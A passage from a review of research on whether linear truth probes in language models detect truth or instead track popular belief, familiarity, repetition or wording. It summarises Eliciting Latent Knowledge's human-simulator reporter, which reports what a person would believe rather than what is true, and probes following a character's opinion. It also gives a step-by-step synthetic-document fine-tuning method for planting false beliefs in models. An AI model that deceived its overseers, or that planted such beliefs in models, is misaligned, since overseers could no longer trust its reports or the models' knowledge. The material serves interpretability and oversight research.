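Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested for a familiarity signal in four Polish models by measuring how concentrated their internal activity was before they answered questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. This measure separated famous names from real but obscure ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. But the smallest model did not describe any of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, while the largest did so for 19. Separating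 right from wrong answers about famous athletes was much harder. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, but the results were inconsistent across models and the samples were small.

A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places at ten levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Probes trained to separate popular names from invented ones also tracked popularity among the real names, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlations were at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that the probes' scores partly reflect exposure during training.

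Brzezinka then used familiarity probes to predict whether most of a model's answers about a real person or place would be wrong. The probes were not trained on correctness labels, but they reached AUROCs of 0.76 for Bielik-11B and 0.72 for PLLuM-12B. On those answers they could be mistaken for moderately good truth probes, even though they could not distinguish true from false statements about the same name.

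None of these experiments compares a truth probe's scores for individual true and false statements with how often each claim occurs in the training data. OLMo and Dolma make this comparison possible, though a count of exact sentences would miss paraphrases, and a count of names that appear together would include texts that deny the claim. The hardest part would be finding false claims that occur as often as ordinary true ones. Many people usually believe a false claim that thousands of documents repeat, so a test of familiar falsehoods will often also test popular belief.

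## Misconceptions and other widely held false beliefs

Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but it is not. A truth probe should label that statement false, while a probe for popular belief should label it true. The two probes would give almost identical answers on ordinary statements, such as those about which country a city is in. Misconceptions are a better test of whether a probe tracks truth or what people say, because the common answer is false.

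*TruthEval* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) defines a misconception as a false statement that scientists have often debunked but most people still believe. It distinguishes misconceptions from conspiracy theories, which only a small group believes, and from controversies, which have many people on each side. The dataset contains 102 misconceptions and 263 conspiracy theories, all labelled false. A probe that tracks truth should give both groups similarly low scores, while one that tracks popular belief should score the misconceptions higher. But Khatun and Brown sorted the statements by judgement and didn't measure how many people believe each one. For example, they list the claim that chocolate speeds up weight loss as a misconception, though most people probably don't believe it.

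What most people believe can also differ from what most texts state. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) compares people and language models on myths such as the claim that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained. Both the myths and their refutations are easy to find online. If the refutations are more common in the training data, a probe that tracks the majority of texts will label the myth false, just as a truth probe would. A misconception can therefore distinguish the two kinds of probe only if the false version is more common in the training data.

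### Knowing the answer or predicting what people would say

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the distinction behind this test. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what will happen in the vault and predicts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on simple scenarios in which people can be confident of the right answer.

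This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond as being and expresses that in human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person would conclude. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. The predictor has to represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, so the direct translator can report the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe because a person watching the video would think so.

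As long as people label the training scenarios correctly, both reporters get every one right, so training accuracy cannot show which one the developers have built. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the problem and also describes answers that humans would judge true as a natural but undesirable result of such training.

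The same ambiguity applies to a truth probe, which is a very simple reporter. It may be worse for language models, because they are trained to predict what people write, and representing what a person would say helps with that task.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their statements could not separate truth from common belief. They deliberately left out the kind of misleading material that tests for misconceptions. In one of their test sets, the labels reflect human opinion. It contains 4,450 statements written by a GPT-3 model, and they used only statements whose truth or falsehood the human labellers agreed on. A probe that perfectly predicted the labellers' opinions would therefore score 100% on it.

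### Probes that follow someone's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show how easily a probe can pick up an opinion instead of the right answer. They examined the method of Burns and colleagues, which uses no truth labels. For each question, the method compares a "yes" version x⁺ with a "no" version x⁻ and minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

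where p is the probe's output. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that gives both versions about 0.5.

A short proof makes Levinstein and Herrmann's objection to this method precise. Let h be 1 if most people would answer "yes" to the question and 0 if they would answer "no". A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss (h − h)², which is zero. One of its two outputs is always zero, so the second term is zero too. A probe that perfectly tracks popular belief therefore has the lowest possible loss. The same proof works for any yes/no property of the questions, so a low loss is no reason to think a probe tracks truth in particular.

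Farquhar and colleagues then tested which property such probes find in practice. They gave Chinchilla-70B film reviews and a prompt describing an expert called Alice, whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. They added a verdict from Alice to each review, positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but not the review's sentiment, even though a plot of the hidden states showed that both were present. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general position without stating her verdict on each text. On texts about companies, where her opinion differed from the right answer, almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method still learned her opinion. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

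Labels would solve the problem in the film-review experiment, because Alice's verdicts were random and only the sentiment would predict the labels. But if opinion and truth agree throughout the training data, labels cannot separate them.

To test supervised probes, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained the probes on the "Alice" prompts, where the model's output and the correct answer agree, and tested them on the "Bob" prompts.

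In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. The average AUROC was 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob and 0.87 for one trained on the truth, so a 75% recovery corresponds to about 0.79.

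These probes separated the truth from one character's answers, but a popular misconception is a harder case. Fine-tuning taught each model to give correct answers in prompts with Alice's name and mistaken ones in prompts with Bob's. With a real misconception, the model may have seen the wrong answer more often than the right one, and there is no name to identify which answer is wrong.

### What probes score on TruthfulQA

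The standard collection of misconceptions is TruthfulQA, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that the best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were less truthful, which would be expected if they had learned popular errors more thoroughly. The human score shows that the people tested did not share most of these misconceptions, at least when they answered the questions.

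According to *HalluLens* (2025), the false answers appear frequently in training data, but some of the reference answers are wrong or outdated. A moderate number of such errors would not hide the difference between truth and popular belief. If the labels were swapped in 5% of answer pairs, a perfect truth probe would still match the labels in 95% of pairs, while a perfect popular-belief probe would match them in only 5%.

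Kenneth Li and colleagues trained linear probes on TruthfulQA in 2023 and found that shifting a model's activations along a truth direction could make its answers more truthful. Later probes have done well on the dataset. *DePass* (2025) reports that probes trained and tested on TruthfulQA and CounterFact often exceed 90% accuracy in the middle and late layers of Llama and Qwen models. Haller and colleagues obtained an AUROC of at least 0.75 with a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B before they rewrote the text. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were at least 80% accurate on TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks. Methods that compare several sampled answers stayed near chance on TruthfulQA.

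These scores seem to rule out popular belief, since a popular-belief probe should do worse than chance on TruthfulQA. But that reasoning holds only for a probe trained on other data. In TruthfulQA, the popular answer is usually the false one, so a probe trained there can learn to reject whatever is popular:

| What the probe detects | Score on plain facts | Score on misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
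| Truth | High | High |
| Popular belief | High | Low |
| Unpopularity | Low | High |

Training on plain facts could produce either of the first two probes, and training on misconceptions could produce the first or the third. A high score on the same kind of data as the training set cannot tell them apart. (Wording is another possible cue, since *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) finds that TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more hedged.)

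*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes a probe trained on TruthfulQA that beat two output-based methods by nearly 20 percentage points on held-out questions from the same dataset but failed to generalise to eight other datasets. A probe that detected unpopular claims would fail in this way, and so would one that had learned the dataset's wording.

### From plain facts to harder cases

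The decisive test is to train a probe only on plain facts and check whether it ranks the true answer above the popular false one. Research on transfer has mostly addressed related questions. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to MMLU exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, so a direction learned from simple facts can work on much harder material. But the wrong options in an exam are not necessarily what most people believe.

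*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examines the conflict between truth and opinion more directly. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to agree with the user. The falsehood then matches the user's opinion, which may not be a popular one. Transfer between the five types and sycophancy was better in base models than in chat models, so the failure may come partly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

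Neither result shows whether a probe trained on plain facts would work on the questions in TruthfulQA, or in which of its 38 categories it would fail. Its performance could vary considerably between categories, because the language model's training text may refute a common superstition many times but a common error about the law only a few times.

### Falsehoods that people once accepted

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides a related test using beliefs from the past. The researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, then scored statements tied to 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler.

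For each character, a Claude model wrote 120 statements that are false today but that people of the character's time accepted. One of Darwin's is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which refers to a substance physicists once thought filled space. Claude also wrote 120 falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as invented events and errors already debunked by then. Since the statements in both groups are false today, a difference in score between the groups would suggest that acceptance affects the probe.

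In the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, the two groups had nearly the same average score. An appendix gives these averages, apparently for the unmodified Llama model:

| Statements | True today? | Accepted at the time? | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted truths | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
| Accepted falsehoods | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| Never-accepted falsehoods | No | No | −0.97 |

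The probe, which was trained on plain facts, scored accepted truths well above falsehoods that people had once accepted, with a difference of 1.51. It scored the once-accepted falsehoods 0.13 lower than the never-accepted ones, whereas a probe for past acceptance would have scored the once-accepted ones higher.

The researchers also tested truths that people of the time rejected, such as germ theory before the 1850s. In the unmodified Llama model, these scored 0.24 lower than accepted truths, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This comparison is less reliable because the topics were not closely matched and because it used layer 30, where the probe was close to chance in another check on statements in chat format.

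### Why accepted falsehoods score 0.43

In the same paper, fine-tuning Llama to play each character raised the probe's average score for accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. On this scale, the average false statement from Marks and Tegmark's data scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The score of 0.43 appears to contradict the previous result because it is not far below the midpoint, but most of it was present before fine-tuning.

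Subtracting the increase gives a starting score of about 0.38. For Qwen, the score is 0.36 and the increase is 0.04, which implies a starting score of about 0.32. Neither starting score appears in the paper, and the subtraction assumes that the score and the increase use the same layer, prompt and calibration. A plot of scores by layer in the appendices also shows that scores for accepted falsehoods barely changed from their starting point.

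Before fine-tuning, the never-accepted falsehoods had nearly the same scores as the accepted ones, so they too must have started near the aether's 0.38 if the same scale applies. Acceptance therefore cannot explain the aether's high starting score, although that score might suggest that the unmodified model treated the aether as partly true.

The scale itself probably explains this. Its zero point comes from short, templated and plainly false statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China". Statements about Victorian science or ancient history are more varied and more difficult, so the probe probably separates true from false less sharply there. The accepted truths also fell short of their end of the scale, at 0.86 in the fine-tuned Llama model.

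### A separate direction for acceptance

The model represents the difference between accepted falsehoods and never-accepted ones. A linear probe trained to separate the two was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003.

A simplified example with two coordinates shows how this fits with the score of 0.38. The first coordinate is the truth score, and the second is whether people once accepted the statement:

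- plainly false template statement: (0, 0)
- plainly true template statement: (1, 0)
- never-accepted falsehood: (0.38, 0)
- accepted falsehood: (0.38, 1)

A truth probe reads only the first coordinate and scores both historical falsehoods at 0.38. Another probe can read the second coordinate and separate them perfectly. A falsehood can therefore score well above zero on the truth scale even though acceptance doesn't affect that score.

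The right angle is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.023 by the researchers' estimate. The average scores are more informative because they directly measure how far apart the two groups lie along the truth direction. The second probe may also not detect acceptance. The instructions to Claude asked for superseded theories in one group and included fabricated historical claims in the other, so the probe may have learned to distinguish old theories from invented events.

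Whether a falsehood was widely accepted began to affect its probe score when the model played a character. With the original probe at layer 56 of Llama, a prompt describing the character raised the scores of accepted falsehoods by 0.86 relative to never-accepted ones, and fine-tuning raised them by 0.93, both in the probe's raw units. The right angle does not rule this out, because it describes the hidden states before the role-play, and role-play can move the two groups by different amounts along the truth direction. However, retraining the probe on each fine-tuned model and using a scale from 0 to 1 removed the advantage of accepted falsehoods, with a relative change of −0.03.

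### Past opinion and present opinion

Belief in the aether was once popular among physicists, but modern texts usually describe it as a mistake. A probe that tracked the prevailing view among people or in texts today would classify the claim that the aether exists as false, just as a truth probe would. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe does not respond to every claim with a history of support, but weak evidence that it does not track current opinion.

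A test for current opinion would use the same matching. Researchers would train the probe on plain facts, then compare its scores for current misconceptions with its scores for rarely believed falsehoods on the same topics. They would need surveys to measure how many people believe each claim, and counts of its assertions and refutations in the language model's training data. A probe that tracks popular belief should score the misconceptions higher, even though all the statements compared are false.

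Even this would not separate truth from expert opinion, because researchers rely on experts to decide which popular beliefs are false. In Darwin's time, the same procedure would have labeled "the aether exists" as true.

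## Planting falsehoods in the training data

Surveys and corpus counts can only estimate how often a misconception appeared in a model's training data, but researchers who train the model themselves can control this frequency. They add documents that assert a false claim, then check whether a truth probe's output for that claim changes. The claim is still false, so a change shows that the output depends on the training data. The probe may be responding to the repetition itself or to a change the repetition caused in what the model represents as true.

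### Writing a false fact into a model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, has three steps:

1. They describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises 40,000 documents set in that world. They average about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total.
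3. They train Llama to predict the text of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tends to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations.

One set of documents reports that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. Voters actually rejected it. Whatever Llama learned about the real vote from its original training data can therefore counteract the effect of the new documents.

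The claims fall into four groups by plausibility. The last column describes the stricter of two probe tests, explained below.

| Group | Claims | Example | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024. | Missed all |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved the amendment. | Missed 3 of 5 |
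| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Detected |
| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Detected |

### What the standard probe did

The standard probe was a logistic regression on the edited model's hidden states at layer 35. Slocum and colleagues trained it on 200 true and false answers to questions about real entities, such as whether a named airline is a company or an artist. None of these questions concerned the planted claim, so the labels could not have trained the probe to classify that claim as true.

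They then tested it on 40 multiple-choice questions per claim, each with one option that fitted the planted claim and one that fitted the facts. A question counted in favour of the planted claim only if the probe labelled the planted answer true and the correct answer false. A probe guessing at random would do this a quarter of the time.

After the model was trained on documents asserting false claims, the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false on a high share of questions for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. A persuasive system prompt had a similar effect. Since a prompt doesn't alter the training data, the probe's output can change even when the claim's frequency in that data stays the same.

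The prompted reversals were less stable than the trained ones. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, the probe's outputs shifted back towards the facts more for prompted claims than for trained ones. The models' written answers changed in the same way.

The test does not control for likelihood. Training on the documents should make the planted answer more probable, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of that answer, which may be a single letter. A probe that detected how strongly the model expected the answer could produce the same reversals.

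Slocum and colleagues found more moderate reversal rates when they replaced the multiple-choice answers with ordinary chat replies. But the probe also favoured many of the false claims in the unedited model, which suggests it did not work properly on chat replies. They therefore urge caution about results from other text formats, and the lower rates are not good evidence that the planting was shallow.

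### Why egregious claims hold less firmly

The models also acted less consistently on claims that contradict basic world knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models trained on more plausible claims usually failed to find the planted error in such texts.

Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the unedited model gave to the false option, and this explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

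### A probe trained to find the planted falsehoods

The stricter test looks for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, with labels based on what is true in the real world, and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the planted facts were true, the probe could not succeed by rejecting everything that came from synthetic documents.

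This adversarial probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left out the planted truths, so that the probe could also use traces of the synthetic documents, it detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events, though two still often passed as genuine.

The results for later events are weak evidence about truth, because the model had never learned what really happened. The published list includes the June 2025 shootings of Minnesota lawmakers, which did happen, so it may give the real version of that event instead of the planted one. The three earlier events are better evidence, since the model could have learned the correct outcomes before the researchers planted the false ones.

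A probe may detect a planted falsehood even if the model no longer represents it as false. Slocum and colleagues broke down the adversarial probe's direction into more interpretable features. Some responded to conspiracy theories or false geography, as a truth probe's should, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does, so the probe may have been responding partly to their tone.

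*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic also biases a model's activations towards that topic, and that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces the bias. Slocum and colleagues left out the web pages in the adversarial experiment to save compute, which may have made the planted claims easier to detect.

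### Planting a correlation

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted a misleading pattern without adding any false statements. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and three other attributes. They linked each surname to a particular value, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Each person received the value linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise.

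They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with ρ between 0 and 0.9. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of new people created by changing their middle names. They counted any answer about a new person as a hallucination.

A short calculation shows why confidence should stop working as a detector. Suppose there are 200 possible cities. For a new person, the best available prediction gives the surname's city a probability of

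ρ + (1 − ρ)/200

For a person the model has memorised, the correct city has a probability close to 1.

| ρ | Probability of the surname's city for a new person | Perplexity, if the city is one token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0, perplexity is about 1 for a memorised answer and 200 for a guess, so it easily distinguishes them. At ρ = 0.9, the two values are almost equal, even though the model has no information about the new person except the surname.

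Wang and colleagues tested perplexity, two measures of entropy, an attention score and a linear probe. The detectors' AUROCs fell sharply as ρ rose, and most performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented people. In a variant that correlated the form of a question with the attribute it asked about, perplexity's AUROC was about 1.0 with no correlation and fell far lower as the correlation grew.

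The problem persisted in larger models. Wang and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, and all of them refused less often when the correlation was strong. On real questions, detectors were also barely better than chance when the question and answer shared many Wikipedia articles, consistent with the earlier results on natural associations.

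They also proved a version of the result for a simplified learner that fits all its training data and still generalises well. Labels are +1 or −1 and follow the misleading pattern 99% of the time, so the average label where the pattern predicts +1 is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. As the training data grow, the learner's confidence on new examples that fit the pattern approaches at least 0.98. A detector that flags only answers with confidence below a fixed threshold, set lower than 0.98, will therefore miss these errors.

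The experiment with invented people is a better test of whether a detector can recognise a known person than of whether it tracks truth, because the new people have no birthplace and no answer about them could be correct. Known people who were born somewhere other than their surname suggests would provide a test of truth. With 200 cities and ρ = 0.9, there are about 995 of them among the 10,000 people in the training data. A probe could score "born in" the actual city and "born in" the surname's city for each of them. If it tracks the pattern, the surname's city should score higher. If it tracks the facts that the model memorised about each person, the actual city should.

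### Repetition or acceptance

On one interpretation of the planting experiments, a probe's score depends on how often the training text stated a claim. We would expect roughly this from the artificial language of Ravfogel and colleagues, where the correct answer was the most frequent one. On the other interpretation, the probe tracks what the model has come to accept, meaning it reasons from the claim and keeps to it when challenged. Repetition would then be only one way to make the model accept a claim.

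Several of Slocum and colleagues' results support repetition as the explanation, though they measured the models' answers rather than probe scores. Models typically began to give the planted answer after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. It made little difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none. Even labelling every document as false at the top reduced the effect only for egregious claims.

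Other results are hard to explain by how often a claim is asserted in training. One planted claim was that code reviewers routinely skip sections marked "ignore below". After training on 40,000 different documents, the model gave answers that fitted the claim 80% of the time. After the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated documents, it did so 50% of the time.

The resistance of egregious claims fits both readings. A great many texts state the inverse square law, so 40,000 new documents may not outweigh them. But few texts deny that lightning forms perfect triangles, another of the egregious claims. If that claim resisted as strongly as the one about gravity, the number of contrary statements would not be enough to explain why, and the claim's conflict with general knowledge would have to be part of the explanation.

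*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It planted false versions of 12 facts in Qwen3.6-27B using two datasets. One came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood without admitting that it was false, and the other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which it was true. The datasets used the same question templates and had similar lengths, and neither included the instructions.

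They measured the result with a truth probe:

margin = (average score of true statements − average score of planted statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive margin means that the probe still ranks the truth higher. After training on the coherent world, most margins were negative. After training on instructed assertions, margins stayed positive more often, although all the models asserted the falsehood in their answers. This suggests that the probe tracks whether a model accepts the claim, because the models had similar amounts of training on the same falsehood. However, the datasets were imperfectly matched, since the coherent-world data also described the claim's consequences, and a classifier using only the words could tell the two datasets apart.

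Among models trained on instructed assertions, those with larger margins also gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. How often the training data stated the claim would not obviously predict this. But there were only 12 facts, and the strength of the model's original knowledge could have driven both the margin and the behaviour.

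### When measures of acceptance disagree

Another experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues complicates the choice. They trained models on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then tested them on new questions. The models wrote answers about as wrong as those in their training data, and the probe became worse at distinguishing such answers from true ones as the training data became more wrong. Yet on multiple-choice questions, the models still gave the true answers higher probability.

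The test questions were new, so repetition of their answers in training cannot explain the probe's scores. Judging by their multiple-choice preferences, the models had not clearly accepted the answers either. The probe may instead have tracked what the models were likely to write.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed a claim in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and examined the middle layers with their Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state into the words it makes more likely in the output. At each of these layers, they counted how many of the top ten words were words such as "false" or "mistaken".

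| Model | Claim in the prompt | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one falsehood | That falsehood | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one falsehood | Other falsehoods | 0.324 |

Document training removed almost all sign of disbelief in the planted claim. It also lowered the count for unrelated falsehoods, which the documents had not asserted, by about 39%. After the same training, the average probability the model gave that invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Part of the change is therefore a general tendency to accept what the prompt presents.

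Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about roughly a thousand claims, putting the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. When they put a new falsehood in the tag, the count was only 0.013, even though the model had never trained on documents about it. Removing this sign of disbelief therefore doesn't require repeating the particular claim in training. But a low count did not guarantee a firm belief. After two challenges from the user, this model stuck to the falsehood in 47% of conversations, and the count for a claim did not predict how often it did so.

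### Measurements that would separate the readings

Three kinds of training data would help, if researchers applied the same probe after each:

| Training data | If the probe tracks repetition | If the probe tracks acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that assert the claim | Score rises | Score rises |
| Chats in which the assistant pretends that the claim is true | Score rises | Little change |
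| Documents that imply the claim but never state it | Little change | Score rises |

Slocum and colleagues have already trained models on chats of the second kind. Those models stopped giving the false answer once the instruction to pretend was removed, so probing their hidden states would be an easy first test.

The third kind needs more care. Under an inverse cube law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. Researchers could remove every statement of that consequence from the documents, then check whether the probe labels it true. The models can draw such inferences, since they applied planted claims to questions several steps removed, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs after training on a false oven temperature. The researchers would also have to compare consequences with similar log probabilities, because a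 model that accepts the inverse cube law will assign a higher probability to the text "an eighth".

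## Wording, sentiment and other conspicuous features

If the true answers in a training set tend to be longer, more hedged or more often negative than the false ones, a supervised probe can learn those features and score well without any information about the facts. Unsupervised probes don't learn from labels, but they tend to pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states, which may be a character's opinion or the political slant of a claim.

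### Six features of the answer text

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how much style alone reveals about the labels in TruthfulQA. They used a version with 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. From the text of each answer, without the question, they computed six features:

- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
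- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the share of words that are different from each other.

A logistic regression on these six numbers was 68.9% accurate on held-out questions, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation contributed most. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%, and with both negation features removed, the AUROC fell to 0.592. Negation is predictive partly because the correct answer to a question that invites a misconception is often a denial. Such denials are appropriate, but they allow a probe to succeed without identifying which claims are misconceptions.

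The same six features separate the labels in several other datasets:

| Dataset | What the labels distinguish | AUROC of the six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct and invented answers to general questions | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Correct and invented answers to medical questions | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers and misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | How one sentence relates logically to another | 0.641 |
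| BoolQ | "Yes" and "no" answers about a passage | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Sensible and unsuitable ways to do everyday tasks | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so counting words is nearly enough to tell them apart. In MedHallu, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.710, and the other features account for the rest of the separation.

### Removing the most revealing pairs

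Namjoo and colleagues also developed an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that discards question-answer pairs until the six features are no longer much use. It works as follows:

1. Fit the logistic regression, which gives each feature f a weight β_f.
2. For each pair, compute the gap Δ_f between the correct and the incorrect answer on each feature, in standard deviations.
3. Score the pair by adding up |β_f|·|Δ_f| over the features whose gap has the same sign as the average gap in the dataset.
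4. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit everything, and repeat until the AUROC on held-out pairs is no higher than a chosen limit.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that do not push the AUROC over the limit.

Suppose correct answers in a dataset generally have more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.2 for length. In one pair, the correct answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher than the incorrect one on negation and 0.5 higher on length, so the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. In another, the correct answer is 1 lower on negation and 2 higher on length. Only the length gap counts, so the pair scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The algorithm removes the first pair and keeps the second, where the negation gap goes against the main pattern.

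With a limit of 0.53, the algorithm kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the six features had an AUROC of 0.528 on them (95% confidence interval 0.503 to 0.557). Refitting after every removal matters, because the researchers could not get the AUROC below 0.58 when they computed the scores only once, at the start. An older method, AFLite, removes the pairs that are easiest to classify using a neural network's representation of the text. It left an AUROC of 0.603 when it kept the same number of pairs, probably because it does not target these six features.

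Pruning has an advantage over writing new false statements with matched perplexity, because the labels of the remaining pairs have already been checked. But the pruned dataset is matched only on the six features in the audit. A probe that reads thousands of numbers per hidden state could still detect other differences in style.

### Probes that follow the style

A cue in the text is a problem only if probes use it. To test whether they do, Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on nine models' frozen representations of TruthfulQA answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs about similar misconceptions, with the stylistic cues reversed so that the true answer was a bare positive assertion and the false one was longer, hedged and opened with a negation. For a second set of 131 pairs, on neutral factual topics, they told the language model that wrote the answers to write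 naturally and not to adjust negation, hedging or length.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the classifier ranked the true answer higher, for five of the nine models and for the six features alone.

| Representation | Reversed style, trained on all 790 pairs | Reversed style, trained on the cleaned 476 | Natural style, all 790 | Natural style, cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
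| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Six features only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 | 0.679 |

The probe on Llama-3.2-3B preferred the false answer in almost three-quarters of the reversed pairs. Training it on 476 randomly chosen pairs gave an average of 0.242, so the improvement to 0.450 came from the algorithm's choice of pairs to remove, not from the smaller training set. Cleaning the data improved results statistically significantly for five of the nine models.

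However, cleaning did not produce good truth probes. The Llama probe was still slightly below chance on the reversed pairs. The six features scored 0.679 on the natural pairs, so even these answers differ in style. None of the nine probes trained on the cleaned data matched that score, so their scores of 0.48 to 0.67 are weak evidence that they detect truth. These results come from fairly small models and a difficult training set, and a probe with a stronger truth signal might be harder to mislead.

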